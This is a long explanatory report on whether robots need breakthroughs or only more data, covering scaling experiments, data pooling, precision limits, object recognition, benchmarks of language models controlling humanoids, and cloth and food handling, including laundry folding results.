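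The scaling experiment used only about 20,000 of those hours to limit the amount of computing needed. Engineers pretrained versions of a five-billion-parameter network on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the 20,000 hours, then gave every version the same further training on robot recordings. Robots then had to put away shoes, pack bags and tidy tables and sofas in places they had never seen. A version with no gripper data succeeded 26% of the time. Success rose to 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. On the shoe task alone, success rose from zero to 75%.

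The failure rates were therefore 47%, 31% and 25%. Suppose they follow A·D^(−α), with no floor. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours the data grew 8-fold and failures fell by a factor of 1.88, so α = ln 1.88 / ln 8, or about 0.30. This curve gives 31% at 10,000 hours, which matches the measurement. Extending it gives:

| Failure rate | Hours of gripper data |
|---|---|
| 15% | 100,000 |
| 10% | 410,000 |
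| 5% | 4 million |
| 1% | 800 million |

By this estimate, existing data collections could be enough to train robots that succeed 90% of the time, but 99% success would take 2,000 times as much data.

Even that may be optimistic, because a curve that levels off at 10% failures fits the same measurements almost as well. It gives 30% at 10,000 hours instead of 31%. At 100,000 hours the two curves differ by only about two percentage points, and it would take roughly a thousand robot trials to tell them apart. But only the curve that doesn't level off eventually reaches 1% failures.

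However, the calculation changes only the amount of gripper data. Doubling the size of the network also raised success from 75% to 79%, and fine-tuning on a particular job helps too. With an average of less than ten hours of fine-tuning data per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time on four new tasks, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5.

### Data from different robots

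Companies would need less new data if they could pool recordings from every robot. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an attempt to do this with about 38,100 hours of data built entirely from public recordings. Pooling is difficult because robots record movement differently. One dataset lists joint angles and another lists hand positions measured from the base of the arm, so the same number can mean different things in each.

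The engineers described every robot using the same 80-slot format. Each arm has fixed slots for its joints, hand position, gripper and fingers, and the slots for missing parts stay empty. The engineers also described hand movements from the camera's point of view, so movements that look alike get similar numbers.

They then trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data and tested them on 154 tasks not in the data. With the common form, the prediction error fell steadily as the data grew. Without it, the error in hand movements was much higher and erratic, and more data did not reliably reduce it. When a real robot had to do new tasks using skills mostly demonstrated on a different robot, it succeeded in 55% of trials with the common form and 7.5% without it.

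Both sides can cite this result. Pooling data from many robots helped, as the scaling argument requires. But it helped only after people had designed a good format for the data, which is close to what Brooks says about speech and images. This format, however, consists of geometry and bookkeeping and needed no new sensor.

In the same report, more pretraining data made no clear difference in simulated scenes like those used for fine-tuning. When the engineers changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height all at once, the success rate rose steadily with more data, to 50% or 57% depending on how the policy controlled the arm. A company that tested only in familiar scenes could therefore wrongly conclude that more data doesn't help.

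### Prediction error and task success

Generalist AI's scaling law predicts how closely a network's movements will match recorded ones. A closer match does not guarantee that the robot will finish the job, which is what matters to a customer.

In the earlier cup example, half the demonstrators pass the cup on the left and half on the right, each by 10 centimetres. A policy that aims straight at the cup always hits it, but is only 10 centimetres from every demonstrated path, so its mean squared error is 100. A policy that always passes on the left never hits the cup, but it matches half the demonstrations exactly and is 20 centimetres from the other half, so its mean squared error is 200, twice as high.

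Averaging also gives every moment equal weight. A centimetre of error matters when the arm is closing on the object, but that takes perhaps a tenth of a second. For most of a recording the arm is moving through empty air, where the same error makes no difference.

Errors also build up. In a prediction test, each prediction starts from a situation a person reached, but a working robot has to carry on from its own mistakes. If a job takes 200 decisions and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the robot finishes 13% of the time. At 0.1%, it finishes 82% of the time. But cutting the risk from 5% to 2.5% would still leave it failing more than 99% of the time, so a customer might not notice a large improvement in prediction.

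Generalist AI partly addresses this with a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which penalises a network for proposing movements unlike the recorded ones. Models that scored well on both measures tended to do better after fine-tuning. In robot tests by Generalist and Xiaomi, versions with more pretraining data had lower prediction errors and succeeded more often. Prediction error is therefore a useful guide and easy to measure, but a forecast of it does not establish how reliable a robot will be.

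### The cost of precision

Precise work may need far more data than tidying a sofa. In *The Curse of Precision* (July 2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues trained more than 100 policies in simulation to measure how much more. In one task, an arm pushed a square peg into a square hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 millimetres. Each doubling of the demonstrations cut failures by about 39% at 10 millimetres, but by only 12% at 4 millimetres.

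They summarised the results in a second law:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, P is the clearance in millimetres, and m, n and c are fitted constants. For the peg at 90% success, m is 28.62, n is 7.42 and c is 2.35. The paper doesn't name the base of the logarithm, but its two sets of constants agree only if the base is 2. On that reading, the law gives:

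| Clearance | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 28 million |

As the clearance approaches 2.35 millimetres, the number grows without limit. If the law holds, no amount of data would get this robot to 90% on a tighter fit. Many factory parts fit to within a fraction of a millimetre.

However, the limit depends on the whole system, and engineers can change it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, while changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The program that produced the original demonstrations stopped to correct its aim at the mouth of the hole, so the demonstrations paired nearly identical pictures with different movements. A replacement program that pushed straight in succeeded only about 50% of the time at 5 millimetres, compared with 98% for the original,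 but its successful attempts were easier to copy.

So even where more data barely helps, a cheap camera or better teaching may be enough, and neither is a breakthrough. The largest numbers in the table are also very uncertain, because Xu and colleagues trained on sets of a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, ran each combination once and extrapolated the rest. Their policies had no pretraining on other robot tasks, so the law may not apply to a large VLA. Physical Intelligence's robots have put a key in a lock, where the clearance is far less than 2 millimetres. But pretraining doesn't make fine work easy. When the Qwen team gave three models 20 demonstrations of inserting a screw, none succeeded in ten attempts.

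### How fast the data gap is closing

The new datasets are far larger than any Goldberg knew of when he calculated his 100,000-year gap, but they are still tiny compared with the text used to train language models.

| Data | Hours | Years, day and night | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | 38,100 | 4 | Public robot data and altered human video |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | 11 | Hand-held grippers |
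| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | Recording devices and robots at real sites |
| Goldberg's reading time | 1.2 billion | 137,000 | Text |

In November 2025 Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours of recorded data a week to its collection. At that rate the collection would have passed half a million hours in spring 2026, equal to about 57 years of continuous recording.

At a constant 10,000 hours a week, the company would take 2,300 years to reach 1.2 billion hours, but it said that collection was speeding up. At 10,000 hours a week, 270,000 hours would double in about six months. If the total kept doubling every six months, it would reach 1.2 billion hours around the end of 2031, or around the end of 2037 if each doubling took a year.

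Changing one assumption can move this estimate from six years to 2,300, so it isn't worth much. Funding is another problem. In the six-month scenario, the last doubling alone would need nearly 600,000 people recording full time and cost about $7 billion at Maniformer's price of $12 an hour. Investors might pay that if robots were already earning money, but probably not otherwise.

The hours aren't equivalent either. Nearly 25,000 of the Qwen team's 38,100 hours come from the same 1,933 hours of human video, redrawn with different robot arms. The engineers also threw out 81% of the recordings in one part of a public dataset because they failed a check that commands and movements lined up in time. Generalist AI itself found that quality and variety mattered more than volume.

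Training on the same recordings again is no substitute for new ones. *Mind to Hand* fits a formula for this:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repetitions, and R* is a fitted constant for how quickly repetition loses its value. D′ is the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect. D′ never exceeds U(1 + R*), however large R becomes.

Xiaomi's curve happens to give a figure similar to Goldberg's reading time for 99% success at tidying, but that is a coincidence.

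### Learning from human video

Video of people working is much cheaper than robot data, and it would be useful for training if robots could learn from it. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models gain this ability as they scale up. If so, robot data and human video are more useful together than separately, because a model trained on data from enough robots can also learn from the video.

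The Qwen team converted video of people into robot data. Software finds the thumb and fingertips in each frame. It places an imaginary gripper at the midpoint between the thumb and a blend of the index and middle fingertips, and sets the gripper's opening to the distance between them. The software then erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot arm in its place. It also slows the movements by up to four times, because people work faster than teleoperated robots.

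The gains were small. On the hardest simulated tasks, a model trained only on robot data succeeded 54.7% of the time. Adding unaltered human video raised this to 55.0%, and the converted video raised it to 58.7%. The biggest improvement came in a separate test with new camera angles, where success rose from 72.8% to 80.0%.

These numbers come from under 2,000 hours of original video, so they don't show what millions of hours would do. The conversion also reduces a hand to two fingers that open and close. Better software could recover more of the finger movements, but that would not answer Brooks's objection about touch.

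### Whether better language models make better robots

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, so robots should automatically benefit from some of the progress in language models. The Qwen team tested this by comparing its full model with a version that had no robot pretraining. The two did about equally well when instructions were reworded or the lighting changed. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the version without robot pretraining succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 76% for the full model. In another test, clutter on the table cut that version's success rate from 72% to 25%. The vision-language model could already interpret words and scenery, but coping with clutter and unfamiliar starting positions required robot data.

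Learning to move can also damage what the model already knows. *Mind to Hand* found that training on many robots' movements made its model more accurate but worse at unfamiliar instructions, such as one to move "the animal that eats bamboo". A later training stage that included written reasoning repaired this.

The humanoid test in which no model loaded any laundry shows what language models can do without this extra training. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model got five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine models, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

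The scores, which include partial credit, rose quickly from one version to the next. According to Laurente-Ticong, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. The robot and the tasks were the same, so the gains came from the language models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than three months before the test, and few robot companies can show such a large improvement so quickly.

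But most of the successes needed little skill with the hands. Astra got top marks for walking through a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor, and those four tasks probably account for 40 of its 61 successes. When models put a box on a shelf, they always squeezed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate trial with a dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they recognized that it was fragile.

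Other tests show the same split. Astra briefly led specialised robot models on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that its lead came from tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled to insert tubes into a rack, and with a couple more tasks like that it might not have come first. In RoboColiseum, another simulated test, four leading language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy at general manipulation such as opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands after a hint to hold the handles.

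A hint like that is easy to put into words, so better language models may soon no longer need it. Speed is a harder problem. Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes.

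Language models could also help robots without controlling them. Understanding Robots predicts that roboticists will use Astra to build simulated environments and generate training data. Computing power would then supply experience for robots, as it does for Go programs that play against themselves, but only for tasks where the simulation is accurate enough.

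## Recognising objects and judging their state

The kitchen argument starts with recognising ingredients in any state. "Object recognition" covers four tasks, and robots do some of them far better than others. Suppose someone asks a robot for the open jar of mustard at the back of a fridge. The robot has to name objects, to tell mustard from mayonnaise. It has to outline the jar by separating the pixels that show it from those that show the milk carton in front. It has to find the jar's pose, which is three numbers for position and three for orientation. It also has to judge the jar's state, such as whether the lid is loose or the glass is wet, and decide where to hold it.

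General vision models can now name most objects at the level of "jar" or "onion", but they are weaker at exact identities. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Choose What to Manipulate* that general-purpose detectors reliably find a "drink" but struggle to tell brands apart. In a February 2026 test that accepted only the exact name, such as the breed of a dog, the best model scored 47.4%, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. Newer models have since replaced it, and a robot can often read the label anyway. Overconfidence may be a bigger problem, because the tested model gave its answers at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases, so a robot relying on it would seldom stop to check.

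Outlining objects has advanced nearly as far. A program called SAM2 can trace an object through a whole video from one point on it, and Wu's team used it to label training data without drawing anything by hand. Pose is harder to estimate. Software can fit a computer model of a rigid product to the measured surface, but cloth and dough have no fixed shape to fit. Judging state is the least tested of the four tasks. Newman still considers picking an object out of a crowded scene and seeing where to grasp it unsolved.

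### Why depth cameras fail on glass and metal

Many robots find an object's pose with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible point. One common type projects an infrared pattern and views it from a few centimetres to the side. The nearer the surface, the further the pattern shifts in the image:

z = f·b/d

Here z is the distance, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is the gap between projector and camera, and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 600 and b = 5 centimetres, a box half a metre away gives a shift of 60 pixels. An error of one pixel makes the measured distance wrong by about 8 millimetres.

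The method only works if the surface scatters the pattern back to the camera. Polished metal reflects it in another direction, black plastic absorbs it, and clear glass lets it through, so the camera may measure the shelf behind a bottle instead of the bottle. The camera also can't measure the hidden side of an object. In a pile, the visible patches of several items can look like one bumpy surface.

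When depth readings are poor, engineers can fall back on colour. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes a warehouse robot that chose its grip from the shape of the surface when the depth readings were good, and otherwise aimed for the middle of the item in the colour image, which was less precise. Engineers can also train a network to estimate depth from colour, using simulated glassware whose true distances they know. Many VLAs use no depth readings and learn movements directly from ordinary images, where a glass still shows edges and highlights, but this requires more examples.

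A robot's camera cannot show what is behind a cereal box. A neural network may predict it well, but the robot has to move the camera or the box to find out.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a contest in which robots picked products from storage and, in the later years, also stowed them.

| Year | Products | Winner's picking | Winner's stowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25, all known in advance | 10 of 12 items, 148 of 190 points | Not in the contest |
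| 2016 | 39, all known in advance | 9 of 12 items, 105 of 185 points | 11 of 12 items, 214 of 246 points |
| 2017 | Half unknown until 45 minutes before a run | 9 items | 14 of 16 items; 272 points for both tasks |

The Amazon Picking Challenge changed its rules every year, so scores from different years are not comparable. In the first contest, the 26 teams made 36 correct picks between them and about half scored nothing, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016). Some rubber ducks came in plastic bags and others didn't, and the bag alone dramatically affected the robots' perception.

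The winners' accounts suggest that recognition soon stopped being the main obstacle. *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*, by Eppner, Höfer and colleagues, reports that when the 2015 team later repeated the contest in its laboratory, 35 of 120 attempts failed. Recognition caused 13 of those failures, more than anything else. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, by Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), reports that the 2016 winner's network could find and name every product in a picture almost flawlessly in 0.15 seconds. Reflective packaging still spoiled the robot's estimates of items' position and orientation, but most of its difficulties came from planning arm movements that avoided collisions. It also had to move five items that were blocking others.

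In 2017 Morrison's team had to teach its robot new products on the day. The team photographed each one in seven poses, which took about seven minutes for the whole set, and then trained the network for another half hour. The outlines were still rough. The team measured them with a score that combines precision P, the share of pixels labelled as an item that really belong to it, with recall R, the share of the item's pixels that the network finds:

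F₀.₅ = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight, because a gripper that aims at a wrongly labelled pixel may grab the neighbouring item. The network scored 0.62 out of a possible 1, and did worse as the clutter increased.

It won anyway, partly because the robot started with items near the top of the pile that it could identify with the most certainty. Suction also helped. The 2015 winners had put a suction cup on the nozzle of an ordinary vacuum cleaner, and it held most products wherever it touched them, so the robot did not need to know their exact position and orientation.

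Commercial picking robots benefit from similar shortcuts. Ambi's parcel sorters can take whichever parcel is easiest to reach and read its destination from the label, whereas a cook who needs a particular jar can't choose whichever is easiest to reach. Amazon's newer Vulcan robot uses touch as well as cameras.

### The Galbot pharmacy robot

The Chinese company Galbot had to train its robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse to pick up each new product the warehouse added. A reporter for Understanding AI watched the robot in May 2026 as it took boxes off a shelf and put them in a chute for delivery workers. It needed about 40 seconds per item, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

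The retraining is good evidence that the robot's skill didn't transfer to new products, but it doesn't show that recognition was at fault. The robot may have identified a new box correctly and still gripped it badly. The slow pace is even weaker evidence of a vision problem, since the 2016 contest winner needed only 0.15 seconds to identify everything in a bin. Nearly all of the 40 seconds was probably spent moving and gripping.

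Galbot's robots also work in shops. One began serving at a Beijing drugstore in March 2026 (CGTN, 2026), and BOL News' *China deploys first AI robot pharmacist in Beijing* reports the developers' figure of a 99.5% grasping success rate. ChoZan's *Galbot G1 and What a Wheeled Humanoid Means for Operations* cites a range of up to 5,000 products and a peak capacity of 370 orders a day. At about one order every four minutes around the clock, even 40 seconds per item would be fast enough for small orders.

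Conventional automation is faster. A robot system in a Shanghai hospital pharmacy takes about 10 seconds to find and place a box of medicine, according to its maker, ABB, in *Robots revolutionize drug dispensing at Shanghai Seventh People's Hospital*. Galbot's advantage is supposed to be flexibility, so having to train for each product is a major drawback. A pharmacy could accept minutes of training per product, as in 2017, but hours of demonstrations for each of 5,000 products would be a serious expense.

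### What vision tests show

Tests of general vision models can measure perception without involving gripping. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions about text and images. One example, given in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam measures whether a model can answer such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. A robot needs the same consistency because it looks at similar scenes all day.

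Models still get many questions about pictures wrong that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly from the picture alone. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if one of three tries was right. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. These scores make the models look weaker than they generally are, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy.

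HumanSightBench also has a category for states and attributes, which is the closest of these tests to judging whether food is ripe or a plate is wet. The best model scored 66.7%. But all eight scores in the category are multiples of one-fifteenth, so it probably contains only 15 questions, which is too few to say much about a robot cook. A single answer would move a score by almost seven points.

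Another test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, measures judgements such as whether a car will fit through a gap. People scored 93.1% and the best model 53.6%, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The testers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to errors in vision and 5% to errors in logic. Giving the models more computation per answer did not help, and the testers concluded that reasoning cannot make up for a model's limited vision.

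That conclusion concerns the time a model spends on an answer, not the effect of more training on pictures. The trend there is better, at least on simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found in June 2026 that two new models could consistently solve many image problems that had defeated the best models a year earlier. But their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's, and the article suggested that improving it might require changes to the models' design. Google also reports significant progress on its own exam over six months.

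### Pointing out the target

Wu and colleagues tried to build a policy that does not have to recognise objects itself. They made a hand-held gripper with a laser pointer. A person points the laser at the target, says its name and performs the task. Software then turns the laser dot into a box around the object in the recorded images. When a robot later does the task, a separate detector draws the box. The policy receives the plain camera image, the same image with the box, and the first boxed image of the attempt. That first boxed image helps the policy keep to the right object when the detector loses track of it.

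The team recorded 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks: throwing away rubbish, fetching a drink, pressing a button and pouring water. Similar-looking objects stood nearby as distractions. On a scale that combines completed steps with speed, the policy with boxes scored between 88% and 95%. A version given written instructions scored between 40% and 63%, even though the team tested it only on objects from its training data. Much of the trouble in clutter therefore came from finding the right target, and a coloured box was enough to solve that problem. Randomly deleting 60% of the boxes lowered the average score on two of the tasks only from 90.5% to 80.8%.

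To measure the effect of variety, the team trained 76 policies on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 kinds of object, with different numbers of demonstrations. Each policy then made 480 attempts with 16 unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place. One of the fitted curves was a power law:

Y = βX^α

Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, X is the number of kinds of object in training, and β and α are fitted constants. The value of α was −0.76 for rubbish and −0.72 for drinks, so each doubling of X cut the shortfall by about 40%. With 16 kinds of object and about 50 demonstrations of each, the score reached roughly 85%. If the power law held, cutting the shortfall to 1% would take about 600 kinds of object, or some 30,000 demonstrations, which a company could easily afford.

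Exponential curves and curves with a permanent floor fitted the results better, and Wu and colleagues conclude that performance levels off. Their objection that a power law implies unlimited growth does not apply to a power law for the shortfall, which only brings the score closer to 100%. The more serious problem is that five values of X, none above 16, cover too narrow a range to show whether the shortfall would settle at 5% or keep falling.

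The study also provides limited evidence about recognition, because it measures how well a policy handles an unfamiliar object after a detector has identified it. The detector must still be able to recognise the object, and Wu and colleagues trained their own because general detectors were too slow and confused similar products. A new brand of drink would require new training pictures, though Morrison's team managed with seven per item.

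### Does recognition need a breakthrough?

Naming and outlining objects should no longer count as problems that need a breakthrough. Models already do both well for ordinary objects, and engineers can teach them to recognise a new product with a few photographs. Estimating an object's pose is mostly an engineering problem, since extra views, colour images and grippers that tolerate small errors reduce the need for perfect depth readings.

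State is harder to classify because only some states are visible. People could answer every HumanSightBench question from the picture alone, so the models do not need a better camera. The same should be true for recognising wilted lettuce or a sauce that is starting to brown. Recent progress suggests that more and better training pictures will help, but vision models may still need a new design, given their poor results on counting and geometry.

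An opaque carton looks the same full or empty, and a stuck lid looks like a loose one. A robot has to lift the carton or twist the lid to find out, and more photographs will not change that. If handling cartons and lids requires a breakthrough, it will be in touch or force sensing.

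## Handling cloth, food and other materials that change shape

Six numbers describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but describing a towel takes far more. A program that represents the towel as a grid of 50 by 50 points, with three coordinates each, has to track 7,500 numbers. Fabric hardly stretches, so most combinations of those numbers are impossible. Fixing the length of each of the 4,900 links between neighbouring points removes roughly one degree of freedom per link, but that still leaves about 2,600. When the towel is crumpled, most of the points are also hidden.

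A towel spread flat on a table takes only three numbers to describe, two for its position and one for its angle. Much of the difficulty of laundry is getting each item out of a heap and flat.

### What makes soft objects difficult

To plan a fold, a program first has to work out the towel's shape. McKenna and Oyekan (2026), in *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation*, write this as a search for the best guess:

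X* = arg min ‖O − R(X)‖

To estimate the shape of a piece of cloth, a program can guess where all its points are, calculate what the camera would have recorded if the guess were right, and compare that with the actual recording. The program looks for the guess with the smallest mismatch. With a crumpled towel, many different guesses fit equally well because the camera can't see the folds inside the heap. Extra cameras help, but they need careful calibration and more computing. Handling the cloth also helps, since gravity pulls out most of the folds when a towel is held up by one corner.

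VLAs skip this estimate and go straight from pictures to movements, but they still need a clear view. When Physical Intelligence's robot opened a thin plastic bag, the bag got in the way of the robot's wrist cameras, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

It is also hard to predict how a soft material will respond when a robot moves it. A block pushed five centimetres by a gripper moves five centimetres, but when the gripper pulls a sleeve, the rest of the shirt may follow or stay put, depending on friction and on which layers lie underneath. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* points out that a towel has no single correct place to hold, and that a slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up or fall.

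Success is harder to define for these materials than for a task like putting a block in a box. McKenna and Oyekan consider a general definition of "folded" or "poured" an open problem, and laundry researchers disagree on what to count. *ALOE* (2026), which describes a way to improve VLAs after their initial training, counts a fold as a failure if the gripper closes on nothing, picks up several layers at once or flattens the garment again halfway through. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from Sunday, which makes a home robot called Memo, allows retries as long as the garment ends up folded and stacked, then takes off a star for each type of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The same robot could score much worse on the first test than on the second, so success rates from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

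### How simulators model soft materials

Engineers would like robots to practise on simulated cloth, as humanoids practised walking on simulated floors. The simplest simulators use a mass-spring model, which replaces the object with points joined by springs. Each spring acts on its two ends with a force

F = k(d − L)

where d is the current distance between the points, L is the spring's resting length and k is its stiffness. The program adds up the forces on every point, including gravity and friction, moves the points forward by a tiny fraction of a second and starts again.

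*Learning Physics-Guided Residual Dynamics for Deformable Object Simulation* (2026) uses depth-camera images to build a model made of points joined by springs. The model's accuracy depends on stiffness, damping, friction with the ground, the maximum distance at which a spring can join two points, and the maximum number of springs per point. Nobody can look up the last two in a table, because they are the programmer's choices about the layout of the springs rather than properties of the material. Solid objects also need extra points inside them to keep their volume.

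A finite-element model divides the material into small triangles or pyramids and calculates the strain in each one, meaning how much it has stretched or sheared. In the simplest case, the stress in a piece is its strain multiplied by the material's stiffness, which can be measured in a laboratory. These models are precise but often too slow to run while a robot is working, according to *Self-supervised Physics-Informed Manipulation of Deformable Linear Objects with Non-negligible Dynamics* (2026). The same paper describes position-based dynamics, a faster method designed mainly to make the motion look right. It moves points in the material directly to positions that satisfy rules such as "these two stay a centimetre apart", without calculating forces.

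None of these methods copes easily with dough, which can split and merge. The material point method uses particles with no permanent links between them. At each step the program copies the particles' mass and velocity onto a grid, calculates the forces there and copies the results back to the particles. *EMPM* (2026) fits such a model to video of real objects from several depth cameras and can keep adjusting it as new video arrives. It outperformed spring-mass models.

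*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) measured how much simulated cloth differs from real cloth. Two robot arms held a rag by its corners and flung it out over a table while a depth camera recorded its shape. The team then repeated the movement in four popular simulators, which between them use mass-spring, position-based and finite-element models. A simulator's error was the average distance from each simulated point to the nearest point on the real cloth.

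When the team flung three real rags of the same size in the same way, a towel rag and a chequered rag ended up in similar shapes, but a linen one landed partly folded. A simulator tuned to the towel would therefore predict the linen rag's shape incorrectly. Simulation errors also grow the further ahead a program predicts, so a robot has to keep checking the real cloth.

Simulated practice can still be useful. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that placed first in a field of 62 teams in the simulated round of a garment-folding contest and second in the final on real robots. The move to real robots took more than simulation. Larchenko matched the simulated cameras to the real ones, varied the training images heavily and collected corrections from a person supervising the robot. The work included few controlled comparisons, so it doesn't show how much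 each step contributed.

### Why food is worse

A robot that pulls a shirt out of shape can pull it back, but it often can't undo changes to food. A simulator of salad-making would have to predict when a leaf tears, and a simulator of tomato-slicing would have to predict how much juice leaks out and how slippery it makes the board. *TacSushi* (Hu, Kogashi and Koike-Akino, 2026) lists the difficulties of handling sushi: rice changes shape and sticks to the fingers, seaweed bends and slips, and small errors of force or timing damage the topping.

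Food also varies from piece to piece and within a single piece. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, say this variation has slowed progress in simulating cutting, which remains difficult to extend beyond simple cuts.

That makes real practice more important, but practicing with food uses it up. A robot can fold the same T-shirt hundreds of times, though somebody may have to crumple it again after each trial, but it can peel each potato only once. If a robot in training went through one potato a minute at 15 cents each, the potatoes would add $9 an hour to the $12 that Maniformer charges for an hour of data. That is a sizable increase but an affordable one. Practicing on good fish would cost much more.

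*Sashimi-Bot* (2025) avoids some of this waste by using a cloth tube filled with rice as a stand-in. Its engineers trained a policy in simulation to straighten a long, soft object by pushing it. The policy straightened the tube in all 30 trials, averaging 1.8 pushes from an L shape and 7.5 from a Z shape. This is stronger evidence about handling shape than about handling fish, because a cloth tube doesn't tear or leave slime on the gripper, although the full system does go on to cut and pick up slices.

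### Laundry

Robots have quickly become better at handling cloth. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain graded laundry folding "validated in lab", the middle of their five grades. Physical Intelligence's robots were folding T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75%. They took about five times as long as a person with a towel, at least ten times as long with jeans, and about twenty times as long with an inside-out T-shirt.

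Part of that success came from practice. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) describes a method in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover. The robot also learns from its own attempts. A second network, called a value function, estimates how many steps remain before the job is done. If a movement brings the robot closer to finishing, the training program labels it as good, and the policy learns to tell good movements from bad ones. Such training can cut failures by half or more. A robot trained this way folded 50 unfamiliar items without interruption in a home it had never been in.

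Businesses already use robots to fold simpler items. DYNA's robots had folded 200,000 towels for laundry customers, and 99% were accepted on quality. In a separate 24-hour run, one folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60% of a person's, but one napkin every 100 seconds seems too slow for that figure unless the fold was elaborate.

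Many failures happen because a robot closes its gripper on nothing and carries on as if it were holding the cloth. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) detects these misses with a small network that compares the depth readings below the fingertips before and after each lift. If the cloth hasn't come up, the arm retraces its path and tries again at least 4 centimetres from any spot where it has already missed. In tests on 33 real garments, the robot folded successfully 75.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. The team needed no new demonstrations of how to recover from a miss. But most trials began with the garment already flat, so the robot rarely had to flatten it first, the stage that makes laundry so difficult.

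In July 2026, the company Sunday reported testing its robot, Memo, on laundry in homes absent from the training data. The clothes started in baskets, on the floor or piled on a bed. Memo folded and stacked them without help in 99.1% of 785 attempts, with a median time of 2 minutes 13 seconds per item. It succeeded with 309 of 312 T-shirts and 18 of 19 blouses. Nearly all the finished folds were rated four or five stars out of five.

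The company also trained versions on smaller shares of its pretraining data, which consists of recordings of people wearing sensors. Every version then got the same further training at Sunday's own premises. Each success rate below comes from 50 trials:

| Share of pretraining data | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
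| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Sunday's first and last robots performed similarly in its laboratory, but in other people's homes the first was useless and the last nearly always worked. This is some of the best evidence that scale can solve a problem with soft materials, though even 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of several per cent. The choice of data also mattered. In another comparison, using an eighth of the data, picked for quality, gave 76% success, while using half of it, picked without regard to quality, gave 64%.

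Sunday left out socks, bras and other underwear because people usually pair, sort or hang them. The 99.1% success rate is also per garment. A load of 20 takes about 46 minutes and, if failures are independent, has an 83% chance of finishing without one. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, reported by Salvador, looks much worse partly because Figure required the robot to complete a whole task, such as making a bed.

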